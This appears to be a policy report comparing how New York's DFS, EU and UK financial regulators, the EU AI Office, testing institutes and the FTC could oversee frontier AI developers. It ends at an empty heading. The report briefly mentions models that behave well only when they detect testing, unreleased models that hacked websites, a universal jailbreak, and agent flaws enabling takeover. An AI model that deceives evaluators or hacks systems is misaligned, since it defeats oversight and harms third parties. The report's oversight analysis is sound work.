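The standard guidance on model risk at banks was SR 11-7, a letter the Federal Reserve issued in April 2011. It led banks to spend heavily on regular validation, documentation and separate teams for managing model risk, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). Banks, especially smaller ones, found that examiners treated it as a set of binding rules. On 17 April 2026 the three federal banking agencies replaced it with shorter and looser guidance, which they expect to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors will not criticize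 a bank solely for ignoring the new guidance, but the agencies can still act if poor model management breaks a law or makes the bank unsafe.

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps the central idea of the old letter, which is "effective challenge". This means that people other than a model's enthusiasts examine it critically. They need enough expertise to understand the model, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing in the company to get something changed. The guidance divides the checking itself into three parts:

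- **Conceptual soundness** covers the model's design, assumptions and data, and the tests its builders ran.
- **Outcomes analysis** compares the model's output with what really happened.
- **Ongoing monitoring** checks whether the model still works as products, customers and markets change.

Effective challenge applies to AI developers almost unchanged. DIGIT could ask a developer who on its staff is allowed to argue against releasing a model, whom that person reports to, and when they last succeeded. The guidance also describes a list of all the models a bank is developing or using. A similar list from each AI developer would be useful to DIGIT, because the riskiest model may be one the public has never heard of. Under the guidance, banks should normally validate a model before first using it, or else limit its use and monitor it more closely. That would also be a sensible standard for AI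 models that developers use internally before they finish testing them.

The three kinds of checking are less reliable for frontier models. A bank can explain why income belongs in a model of loan defaults, but developers have no comparable theory for predicting from a model's design whether it will help someone attack a power grid. The new guidance allows for this kind of difficulty by accepting other evidence, such as comparisons with other models or measures of how interpretable a model is, but those methods are still immature for frontier models.

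Outcomes analysis has a worse problem, because catastrophes don't provide the data it needs. If a bank's model predicts that 2% of 10,000 borrowers will default, the bank should see about 200 defaults, and 500 would show that something is wrong. But suppose an AI developer puts the chance of a catastrophe from its model at 1 in 1,000 a year, when the real chance is 1 in 20. There is still a 0.95⁵, or about 77%, chance of five years without one. After those five years, the supervisor would have very little evidence about which figure was right, and it can't wait for more. Developers can test for dangerous abilities instead, but then someone has to judge how well the test predicts what criminals could do with the model.

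Monitoring fares better, because developers can watch for misuse after release and go back to a model when its users discover something new.

The banking agencies seem to agree that their method doesn't yet suit generative AI (models that produce text, images or code) or agentic AI (models that carry out tasks themselves). They left both out of the new guidance, calling them "novel and rapidly evolving", so banks must decide for themselves how to control such tools. In July 2026, the consultancy CRA still described the agencies' request for information on the subject as planned (*Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI*, 2026). State attorneys general want Congress to take the opposite approach, according to *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026).

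DFS has been less hesitant with insurers. Asrow told state legislators in December 2025 that DFS guidance requires insurers' managers to oversee their use of outside data, and requires thorough documentation and testing of model outputs (Orrick, *NYDFS’ Asrow testifies on AI use in underwriting and insurance policies*, 2025). This testing is mostly for unfair pricing, which DFS can look for by comparing the premiums of different groups of customers. But it has no similar way to find out whether a model would deceive its developer.

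The federal guidance defines model risk as adverse financial consequences, and a bank that relies on a bad model usually loses its own money first. A frontier developer may lose very little if someone else uses its model to hurt strangers, so it has less reason than a bank to check for that danger, and its supervisor has to check more thoroughly.

### Staff, budget and missing skills

Insurance Journal reported that DFS had 1,359 staff and a budget of $345 million in March 2025. Its appropriations, which cap its spending, are higher. The New York State Senate's *Adopted Budget Report* (2026) lists about $506 million for the department's operations in 2026–27. DIGIT gets $10.4 million of that, which is roughly 2% of the total and about half the $21.2 million Hochul requested. This money also has to cover any work DIGIT does besides the RAISE Act.

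With so few developers to supervise, $10.4 million could pay for a reasonable team of lawyers and examiners, but testing models would be harder. To find out whether a model can break into computer networks, testers have to build realistic targets, give the model the right tools and run it many times, since a single failure might be bad luck. For biological weapons, they need specialists who can distinguish dangerous advice from confident but wrong answers. Testing for deception is harder still because a model may behave well only when it detects that it is being tested. DFS's cybersecurity staff are closest to having the right skills, but checking a bank's defenses is different from measuring how well a model can carry out attacks.

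Pay will make such people hard to recruit. PEF (2025), a union that represents state employees, reports a proposed $227 million for DFS personnel in 2025–26 and a planned workforce of 1,441, or about $158,000 a position. That is a good salary for a civil servant, but experienced researchers at frontier developers can earn several times as much. DFS also expected to lose 194 people that year, around one in seven, and to hire 244. Replacing a bank examiner is inconvenient, but if DIGIT had only two people who understood how to test for deception and one left for a developer, it would lose half its expertise in that area and the developer would gain someone who knew how DIGIT worked.

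DFS could hire outside testers instead. By PEF's count, it already had about 95 full-time-equivalent workers on consultants' contracts. It would still need someone on its own staff who could choose good testers and notice when they had done a poor job.

Computing power is a smaller obstacle than it sounds because DIGIT would not need to train models, which is by far the most expensive part. Running a model on thousands of long tasks would still cost money, and studying its weights directly would require secure hardware. A developer could let DIGIT use its own systems, but the developer could then see which tests DIGIT was running and perhaps prepare for them.

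Some of the relevant knowledge is classified. Under a federal executive order, developers may voluntarily give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before a wider release, according to ML Strategies, a government-relations firm. The order covers models that meet classified thresholds for cyber capability, which the government measures with classified benchmarks. The Trump administration reportedly finished the framework in early August 2026 but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

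DIGIT's staff would need federal security clearances to see those benchmarks or to discuss the results freely with federal testers. New York cannot issue these clearances. The US Department of Homeland Security can sponsor state officials for them, but DIGIT would be asking for help from an administration that wants to get rid of many state AI laws. The state's own Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services may be better placed, which is one argument for the legislature's original plan to send it developers' documents.

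DFS exists to keep financial companies sound and make sure they treat their customers fairly. Harris (2023), in *Testimony Delivered to the Legislative Fiscal Committees on the State Budget*, described its mission as building an "equitable, transparent, and resilient financial system". Asrow's 2026 testimony quotes a duty to protect the stability of the global financial system. A model that helps somebody make a pathogen does not directly threaten any of these aims, and a superintendent who has to choose between an insurance crisis and a worrying AI report will feel much more pressure to deal with the insurance crisis.

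Asrow's testimony gives some idea of how much DIGIT must compete for attention. She spent pages on insurance premiums, health coverage and fraud, and one paragraph on DIGIT, which she introduced as an online safety initiative. She testified a month before Hochul signed the final RAISE Act, so her priorities may have changed. She also called DIGIT a "stand-alone office supported by DFS". If that means it has its own leadership and a protected budget, the mismatch matters less. But she gave it two aims, to protect New Yorkers and to reinforce the state's position as a place that invests in innovation, and these will conflict when a large developer complains that a rule is driving it away.

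### What happened with the BitLicense

DFS has regulated an unfamiliar technology before. It introduced the BitLicense in 2015, when few regulators had rules for virtual-currency companies, and the first years went badly for applicants. The rule gave DFS 90 days to decide on an application, but the 90 days began only when DFS considered the application complete. Circle received the first license in September 2015. Ripple's subsidiary followed in June 2016 and Coinbase in January 2017, about a year and a half after the rule took effect. DFS had granted only those three BitLicenses by mid-2017, although it also gave a few companies trust charters that allowed similar business.

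About ten other companies stopped serving New York rather than wait, according to press counts in 2015, including the exchanges Kraken and ShapeShift. Critics took this as proof that the rule was too burdensome. DFS could reply that a license is supposed to keep some companies out, and FTX, the exchange that collapsed in November 2022, never had a BitLicense. But we can't tell from the departures alone which companies were dangerous and which just found the paperwork too expensive. In 2020 DFS made entry easier by offering a conditional license to newcomers that worked with a company it had already approved.

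The unit that did this work was small for years, but by January 2024 it had grown from "a handful of employees" to more than 60, according to Adrienne Harris, who took over DFS in 2021 (Harris (2024), in *Joint Legislative Public Hearing on FY 2025 Executive Budget*). During her tenure DFS also imposed its first penalties on virtual-currency companies, which came to more than $140 million. By February 2026 the total was above $200 million, according to Asrow, who called New York's system the strongest in the world. Asrow had run the unit and is not a neutral judge, but DFS did enforce its rules. In January 2023, for example, Coinbase agreed to pay a $50 million penalty and spend another $50 million on compliance, after DFS found, among other failings, a backlog of more than 100,000 unreviewed alerts about suspicious transactions.

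DFS had licensed Coinbase six years earlier. It eventually became a serious supervisor of a technology it had not understood at first, but the industry had grown enormously by then. AI is developing faster, so six years would be far too long for a regulator to take to learn how to supervise it.

The unit's growth is also relevant to who should pay. DFS adopted its regulation for charging virtual-currency companies the cost of their supervision only in 2023, eight years after the license began. Harris credited the new authority and appropriation with making the larger unit possible, though new leadership and the cryptocurrency boom probably helped too. The RAISE Act avoids one of the BitLicense's mistakes by providing for a levy from the start. It also avoids the BitLicense's delays, since developers only have to register and don't wait for approval. If New York later requires approval before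 a model's release, it should hire the reviewers first.

### What happened at Signature Bank

Signature Bank was well within DFS's expertise. DFS and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation both supervised the New York bank, which had about $110 billion in assets. On Friday 10 March 2023, after Silicon Valley Bank failed in California, Signature's customers withdrew about a fifth of its deposits. DFS closed the bank that Sunday, saying its managers had failed to provide reliable and consistent data.

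In an internal review published the following month, DFS put much of the blame on the bank, which had grown quickly, relied heavily on deposits too large for federal insurance to cover, and been slow to fix weaknesses that examiners pointed out. DFS also acknowledged that it had too few examiners, took too long to send the bank its findings, and lacked clear guidance for examiners on when to escalate a problem or turn to enforcement. The review recommended clearer escalation procedures, faster reports, and checks on whether banks were ready for a run.

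Harris explained the staffing in her 2024 testimony by saying that the DFS she inherited was underfunded, with low morale, high turnover, decades-old technology and backlogs everywhere. It also had no framework for responding to financial crises, although the state had created the department in response to one. By the time she testified, she had hired 336 people since January 2022 and started tracking every filing more than 60 days old. Insurance Journal reported that by March 2025 DFS had cleared over 30,000 backlogged filings and recruited its first class of trainee examiners since 2018. In February 2026 DFS moved bank and virtual-currency examinations to a single online portal.

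These substantial improvements address the finding on staffing fairly well. The finding on escalation is harder to resolve, because the number of cleared filings doesn't show how long an examiner's warning now takes to reach someone who can act on it. Slow escalation is the weakness that would matter most at DIGIT. Signature's examiners had noticed real problems, but their department did not get them fixed in time, even though it had inspection powers, long experience of banks and the authority to shut this one down. DIGIT will start with less of all three, and an analyst there who finds something alarming in a developer's quarterly summary will have to persuade colleagues whose main experience is in other fields.

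## How do financial regulators reach AI companies that supply banks?

New York needed a new law to put AI developers under its financial regulator. Financial regulators elsewhere can already oversee some technology companies without an AI law, because banks depend on those companies. If hundreds of banks keep their records on one company's computers and those computers fail, all the banks are disrupted at once, however well run they are. A regulator that supervises only banks can tell them to choose their suppliers carefully, but no single bank has much influence over how a giant cloud company operates. The European Union and the United Kingdom therefore let their financial regulators oversee the most important suppliers directly.

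Suppliers caused about a third of technology failures, according to the first annual report under the EU's rules (Walker, 2026, *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*).

### The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers, investment firms and crypto companies since January 2025. RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?* explains that anyone who sells these firms cloud computing, software, data analytics or network services counts as a technology supplier. A company that sells a bank a subscription to an AI model would normally fit that description, but the EU directly oversees only the suppliers it designates as critical.

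Designation starts with paperwork that financial companies have to keep anyway. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) describes the steps. Each financial company maintains a register of its technology contracts, and three EU authorities (for banking, for insurance and pensions, and for securities markets) collect the registers. Together with national regulators, they then assess how much the financial system depends on each supplier. DORA sets four criteria:

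- how badly a large failure at the supplier would disrupt financial services;
- how important its financial customers are;
- how far those customers rely on it for critical functions;
- how hard it would be to replace.

The authorities notify a supplier that they consider critical, and the supplier can object before they decide. If they designate it as critical, one of the three authorities becomes its "Lead Overseer", and the supplier pays a fee for the oversight. A supplier can also ask to be designated.

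On 18 November 2025 the authorities named 19 companies. Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) sorts them into large cloud companies, data centers, network providers and sellers of specialized financial technology. The list includes Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, IBM, the London Stock Exchange Group and Tata Consultancy Services, according to Insurance Journal's *UK Regulators Agree Deal to Coordinate With EU* (2026). PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers* adds Deutsche Telekom, Oracle and SAP. None of the 19 mainly develops AI models. Google and Microsoft do develop them, but they are listed because so many financial companies use their cloud services.

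The Lead Overseer has much stronger powers than DIGIT. Under DORA, it can ask for contracts, internal policies, security audits and incident reports. A supplier may decline a simple request, though anything it sends must be accurate. If the Lead Overseer issues a formal decision, the supplier has to answer. Investigators can copy records, summon the company's representatives to explain them, and request records of telephone and data traffic. They can also enter business premises and seal them during an inspection. They normally give reasonable notice, except in an emergency or when notice would defeat the purpose. The investigators come from the EU authorities and national regulators, and they must have expertise in technology and operational risk, though not necessarily in testing AI models.

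A supplier that refuses to hand over information or admit inspectors gets at least 30 days to comply. After that, the Lead Overseer must impose a daily penalty of up to 1% of the company's average daily worldwide turnover, for no more than six months. The total is therefore capped at about 0.5% of annual turnover, or roughly $100 million for a company with a turnover of $20 billion. By comparison, New York's maximum for a repeated violation is $3 million.

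The penalty doesn't apply to a supplier that cooperates with the inspection and then ignores the recommendations. The Lead Overseer can only recommend changes. The supplier has 60 days to say that it will follow the recommendations or explain why it won't, and the Lead Overseer can publicly name a supplier that doesn't answer or gives a poor explanation. National regulators then warn the banks, which have to take the risk into account. As a last resort, the regulators can order banks to suspend their use of the service or end their contracts with the supplier.

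The threat to make banks leave a supplier is weakest against the suppliers that matter most. A cloud company is critical partly because banks can't easily replace it, so forcing them to leave could cause the disruption that regulators want to prevent. The threat might work better against an AI developer, if the banks could switch to a competitor's model.

Suppliers based outside the EU are also harder to oversee. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports doubts about how much control EU regulators will have over American cloud companies, even though the list includes some of their EU subsidiaries. The Lead Overseer can inspect premises outside the EU only if the supplier consents and the foreign authority doesn't object. OpenAI and Anthropic have their main offices in San Francisco, so either the company or the US government could block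 an inspection there. The Lead Overseer would then have to work from whatever documents it had and explain how the missing inspection affected its conclusions.

### The UK's critical third parties

The British regime grew out of worries about banks' reliance on cloud companies, which the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee had been monitoring since 2018. In 2021 the committee concluded that relying on a few suppliers could endanger financial stability unless regulators oversaw them more directly (HM Treasury, 2024). Parliament created the regime in 2023, and the regulators' detailed rules took effect on 1 January 2025.

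In Britain the finance ministry, HM Treasury, decides which suppliers are critical. One of the financial regulators usually recommends a company first. If the Treasury sees merit in the recommendation, it writes to the company. The letter begins a three-month stage of a process that takes about six months in all, according to Linklaters' *UK lays out six-month process to choose critical third parties*. The legal test is whether a failure or disruption at the supplier could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it.

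The first four designations of critical third parties took effect on 13 July 2026. They covered the companies through which Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle sell cloud services in Britain. On 17 November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). BlackRock was designated for the investment software it sells to other financial companies. None of the nine is mainly an AI developer.

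The Bank of England, its Prudential Regulation Authority, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) jointly oversee these suppliers. Like the EU's Lead Overseer, they can gather information and investigate. They can also make binding rules for the suppliers and enforce them, according to the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* (2026), so a British supplier has less freedom to disregard regulators' advice. The regime still doesn't amount to a license. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) stresses that designation differs from authorization and that oversight covers only the resilience of services to UK financial firms.

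In *Artificial intelligence in financial services*, published on 20 January 2026, Parliament's Treasury Committee accused the Bank of England, the FCA and the Treasury of a "wait and see" approach to AI. The regime was then more than a year old, and the Treasury had not designated any companies under it. The committee thought progress was too slow and wanted the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026. It also called for regulators to run stress tests of how financial companies would cope with an AI-related shock.

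The Bank of England rejected the description. Breeden (2026), the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, agreed in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* that AI would have broad and probably long-lasting effects on finance, but insisted that the Bank was being proactive. The Treasury replied that it was gathering evidence and expected to make its first designations that year, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026). It kept to that timetable for cloud companies. With a few weeks of the year left, the committee's request about AI providers looks unlikely to succeed, unless Google, Microsoft and Amazon count as AI providers.

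### Why no AI developer is on the lists

In a Bank of England and FCA survey of British financial companies, third-party AI featured in 53% of high-materiality systems, roughly those that matter most to the business (Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). That figure combines all outside suppliers, so it doesn't show that many banks would be in trouble if one developer had an outage.

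Neither the EU authorities nor the Treasury seems to have explained publicly why it has left AI developers out. One plausible reason is that models are easier to replace than cloud providers. A bank that uses a model to summarize documents might switch to a competitor's within weeks, but moving its core records to another cloud can take years. Switching models will get harder as banks build more of their work around AI agents that they have tuned to one model. Even where switching is easy, a flaw in a popular model could lead many banks into the same bad decision before any of them thinks of switching.

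Another possible reason is that regulators can already see part of the supply chain. Many companies use Anthropic's models through Amazon's cloud and OpenAI's through Microsoft's. DORA inspections cover systems that contribute to a supplier's services for financial companies, so a Lead Overseer could probably examine the computers that run a model for a bank. The overseer would learn whether the service was secure and had backups, but little about how the developer trained the model or which dangerous abilities the developer had found in testing.

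### The US Bank Service Company Act

Since 1962, the Bank Service Company Act has let US federal banking agencies regulate and examine certain kinds of work that a bank hires another company to do, as though the bank were doing it on its own premises. The agencies don't have to designate the company first. The bank must notify its regulator within 30 days of signing the contract or of the service starting, whichever comes first.

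The Act's list of services is dated. It starts with tasks such as sorting checks and calculating interest, then extends to other clerical, accounting, statistical or similar functions. An AI model that scores loan applications probably falls within the list. A model that helps the bank's programmers write code is a harder case, because its developer could argue that it sells a general tool and does no banking work.

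A legal right to inspect a supplier may also give examiners only limited access. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2019 that Federal Reserve examiners had visited an Amazon facility in Virginia, where they could read some documents on Amazon's laptops but not take any away. An AI developer would presumably be at least as protective of its model's weights.

### The alarm over Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic's new AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, worried financial authorities because internal tests had found that it could discover hidden software vulnerabilities faster and on a larger scale than any existing tool or human effort. The risk had little to do with supply contracts, since an attacker with such a model could look for ways into many banks at once. Anthropic decided not to release the model publicly. *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*, in the Yale Journal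 on Regulation, describes how the company arranged with the federal government for a small, vetted group of companies to use it for defense, in a program called Project Glasswing.

On 7 April, the day Anthropic announced Mythos, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell privately briefed the chief executives of five of the largest US banks. They wanted to be sure the banks knew about the risk from Mythos and similar models and were defending their systems, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). White House adviser Kevin Hassett later confirmed the meeting and said the bankers had been in Washington that day anyway, according to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026).

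That fast response depended on Anthropic's willingness to talk. The company said it had been discussing with the US government what Mythos could do in attack and defense, and the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell had no doubt that those discussions led to the meeting. Bank regulators received no routine reports from AI developers that would have told them about an unreleased model. If the company had been less forthcoming, they could have first learned about the model from the news or from an attack.

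On 2 March, on the president's orders, the Treasury moved to stop using Anthropic's products, according to CryptoSlate's *Fed, Treasury warn banks*. It isn't publicly known whether anyone at the Treasury or the Federal Reserve had tried Mythos before the meeting. If nobody had, Bessent and Powell were passing on Anthropic's own assessment, or that of other agencies, to banks that had to decide how much to spend in response.

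Bessent and Powell could press the banks to strengthen their defenses because federal regulators oversee them. DFS likewise had authority over the New York banks and insurers it warned. In Europe, the three EU authorities listed emerging technologies and external dependencies among the financial system's main vulnerabilities in their autumn risk update, summarized in the European Banking Authority's *ESAs call for vigilance over external dependencies* (2026). These actions were all directed at the possible victims of an attack and put no duty on the developer.

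To restrict the models themselves, the US government used powers outside banking law. In June it imposed export controls that led Anthropic to temporarily disable two later models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. OpenAI significantly changed its Sol model at the government's request before releasing it. Both companies called the government's moves excessive, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). By July, Bessent had helped draft a plan for a separate AI regulator, partly to address Wall Street's fear of cyberattacks.

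### Harms that banks' regulators would miss

Mythos exposes a gap in the supplier regimes. These regimes are based on contracts between banks and technology companies, but a hacker with a powerful model can attack a bank that has never bought anything from the model's developer. If regulators designated Anthropic as a critical supplier, they could examine whether its service to banks was reliable and secure, but it's unclear whether they could also examine how other people might use the model against banks.

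Harms outside finance are even further from these regulators' remit. If a model gave expert help to a terrorist making a biological weapon, the banks using the same model would notice no interruption and lose no data, so a DORA inspector might find nothing wrong. The UK Treasury expressly limits oversight to the systemic services that a supplier provides to the financial sector. A model that a developer uses only internally would normally fall outside financial oversight too, even if it were the company's most dangerous model.

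There is some overlap in security. An inspector checking whether intruders could break into the servers behind a bank's AI service may also find that they could steal the model's weights, and fixing that weakness would protect everyone. But a developer with no important customers in finance would not get this inspection, however dangerous its models were.

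## What do technology agencies and sector-neutral bodies offer instead?

Several governments have given oversight of AI developers to agencies outside finance. California and Illinois chose their emergency agencies and attorneys general. The EU set up a dedicated AI Office. The UK and US governments created teams that test models but have no power to regulate them. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers in almost every industry, has begun investigating developers under powers it has held for decades.

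| Body | What it may demand | Can it test or block a model? | Staff and budget | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Office of Emergency Services, with the Attorney General | Incident reports within 15 days; summaries of risk from internal use | Neither | Apparently no published figure for AI work | State taxpayers |
| Illinois emergency agency, with the Attorney General | Incident reports within 72 hours; summaries of risk from internal use; redacted audit reports | Neither | Apparently no published figure for AI work | Large developers, through a levy |
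| EU AI Office | Documents, information and access to the model | Can test a model and have it withdrawn from the EU market | More than 140 staff planned in 2024 | EU budget |
| UK AI Security Institute | Nothing; developers cooperate voluntarily | Can test but not block | More than 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year in 2025 | UK taxpayers |
| CAISI (US) | Nothing; developers cooperate voluntarily | Can test but not block | Up to $10 million for its predecessor in 2024 | US taxpayers |
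| FTC (US) | Documents and testimony, during an investigation | No testing program; can seek restrictions after a violation | About 1,200 staff and $425 million in 2025, for all industries | US taxpayers, with part of the cost offset by fees such as those for merger filings |

### Emergency agencies in California and Illinois

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026, about three months after the governor signed it. California could start so soon because it used existing agencies. Developers report critical safety incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which mostly coordinates the response to disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes. The Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation. SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, which the RAISE Act does not, according to Morrison Foerster. Developers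 don't have to register or pay for their oversight.

An emergency agency is a sensible place to send an urgent warning because it has people on duty at night who know whom to call at a hospital or a power company. But it has little experience judging whether a company's technical documents are any good.

In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) explain that under the law, the state trusts developers to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies then check what the companies say. So far California has relied on the companies' word much more than it has checked it. SB 53 does not let the emergency office inspect a developer or test its models, and the report concludes that the state must strengthen its capacity for evaluation and make sure it receives enough information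 about serious incidents.

The report's contributor notes also show how small the pool of experts is. One writer now works for California's emergency office, another has joined Anthropic, and one adviser has joined OpenAI.

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed a similar law in July 2026. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, large developers must register with the state's emergency agency from 1 January 2027. They must report incidents within 72 hours to the agency and the Attorney General, whereas New York's Attorney General has to wait for another office to pass on a report.

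The Act also copies New York's levy and lets the agency recover any deficit from earlier years. Illinois therefore did not need a financial regulator to make developers pay, which weakens one of the more likely reasons New York chose DFS. Penalties that the Attorney General wins go into the office's own fund, which gives it a small financial reason to be strict, although the maximum penalties are as modest as New York's.

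Starting in 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an outside auditor for an annual audit. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) points out that California's and New York's laws have no equivalent. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting experts in frontier model safety. Neither company may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can read the unredacted safety documents, but the developer may require that they be read on its premises and may restrict note-taking.

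The audit addresses a weakness in the New York law, where nobody outside the company is clearly entitled to read those documents. But the audit checks whether the developer complied with the Act's rules on safety frameworks, including whether it followed its own framework, so a company with an undemanding framework could pass and still release a dangerous model. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor. The state has a right only to a redacted copy of the report, so Illinois officials may know less about the developer than the auditor does.

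News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reported in October that California also wants mandatory audits, but that lawmakers are still learning what AI evaluators do.

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favors light regulation, found that the three state laws all rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. It argues that mandatory transparency is the right place to start because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* also describes a consensus forming around published safety frameworks, with further bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. If that is the right approach, the choice of agency matters less at first, because almost any agency can collect documents, and more once someone has to judge whether they are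 good enough.

### The EU AI Office

The EU has gone furthest in combining technical work with legal power. Its AI Act puts duties on the developers of general-purpose models, and the AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces them. The strictest duties apply to developers of models with "systemic risk", who must test their models, reduce the risks they find, secure the models against theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, whatever its developer's revenue. That threshold is a tenth of New York's.

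A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. The AI Office may therefore hear about a model while it is still in training, whereas DIGIT may first hear about one on the day it is released.

These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents from a developer. If these don't show whether the developer is complying, or if the Commission is investigating a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The developer must provide access to the model, which can include the source code.

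The Commission can then require the developer to comply with the Act, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Act calls this a request, but the Commission can fine a company that refuses. The maximum fine is 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with $20 billion in turnover, the maximum would be $600 million, or 200 times New York's maximum.

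The Act does not require approval before release, so a dangerous model could be in use for months while the Commission evaluates it. The Act also mainly covers models that developers bring to the EU market. A company in San Francisco that uses a powerful model only in its own laboratories might have few obligations to the AI Office, even though New York would receive a summary of the risks.

Staffing may also be a problem. When the Commission launched the office in May 2024, it planned for more than 140 people. Only some of them evaluate models, because the office also promotes AI research, drafts policy and coordinates 27 national governments. It has had enforcement powers for only four months, so it is too early to tell whether it can use them well against a large developer.

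### Testing without regulatory power

The UK's AI Security Institute is probably the best evidence that a government can build up testing skill quickly. The government created its predecessor, a taskforce with £100 million, in spring 2023 and launched the institute that November. The institute published its first test results in May 2024. Pay is part of the explanation, as the institute has advertised senior research posts at up to about £145,000, far above most civil service salaries though below what frontier developers offer.

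OpenAI gave the institute access to GPT-5.5 before the model's launch in 2026. According to Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, the testers found a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets around a model's safeguards for many kinds of dangerous request, and published the result. A bank examiner or hospital inspector would have been unlikely to look for such a flaw or to find it.

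The institute could not have made OpenAI fix the flaw or delay the launch. It is part of the UK's technology ministry, has no statutory powers, and tests unreleased models only when developers agree. A developer that dislikes its findings can refuse to share the next model, which gives the institute a reason to go easy on developers. It still published an embarrassing result about OpenAI, which is some evidence that such bodies will be candid, though outsiders cannot know what a tester decided to leave out.

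CAISI does similar work in the United States with less money and from a more awkward position. In 2024, Congress allowed up to $10 million for its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, about what New York has given DIGIT. CAISI's testers are capable. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent that together could have let an attacker take control of computer systems the agent had access to. OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

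But CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Baird (2026), a senior adviser to the commerce secretary under the previous administration, stresses in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* that this agency builds consensus standards and does not regulate. When the Trump administration gave CAISI its current name in June 2025, it described CAISI as "industry's primary point of contact" in the US government for testing. That role depends on good relations with developers and would be hard to combine with punishing them.

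The draft Great American AI Act would greatly increase CAISI's funding. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* describes the bill as an attempt to turn the combined rules of California, New York and Illinois into federal law. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI's June 2026 plan similarly calls for a stronger CAISI and a federal law that is based on those three states' laws and overrides them. A single set of federal rules would save developers duplicate work and leave them fewer regulators to persuade, so OpenAI's support does not show that the arrangement would be strict.

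### The FTC's subpoenas

On 14 October 2026 the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic legal demands for documents. Each was more than 50 pages long and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies (Curi (2026), *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). The FTC also planned to send demands to other AI organizations. On 26 October, the same day Anthropic was pitching its shares to investors, the FTC demanded testimony from the company's executives (Curi (2026), *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

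The FTC, a general consumer agency, needed no AI law for this because it can investigate unfair or deceptive business practices in most industries. It can therefore demand more from a developer than DIGIT can, since DIGIT has no express power to compel documents or testimony.

The FTC can apply its rules on deception to AI safety more easily than its rules on unfairness. If a company advertised its safeguards as reliable while its own records showed that they often failed, the FTC could argue that the company had misled its customers. To show that a practice was unfair, the FTC must prove that it caused or was likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers could not reasonably have avoided the injury, and that benefits did not outweigh it. That test suits a chatbot that harms its users, but is much less suited to a model that helps a terrorist hurt people who never used it, or to one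 that has not yet been released.

The FTC can obtain strong remedies. In 2021 it made the photo company Everalbum delete facial-recognition models built with users' photos, and in principle it could seek a similar remedy from an AI developer. But it usually cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice, and it generally acts after something has gone wrong. The October demands followed months of incidents, including several in which unreleased models hacked websites.

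This investigation is also less independent of the White House than a consumer case might appear to be. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, co-chairs the president's Super Intelligence Force, a group on advanced AI. A week before the subpoenas, the group ordered the whole industry to notify the government immediately of incidents and to fix them, in response to what it called Anthropic's "fraudulent" use of government systems. A developer that receives a subpoena may reasonably wonder whether the FTC is protecting consumers or carrying out the president's policy.

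### Washington's voluntary system

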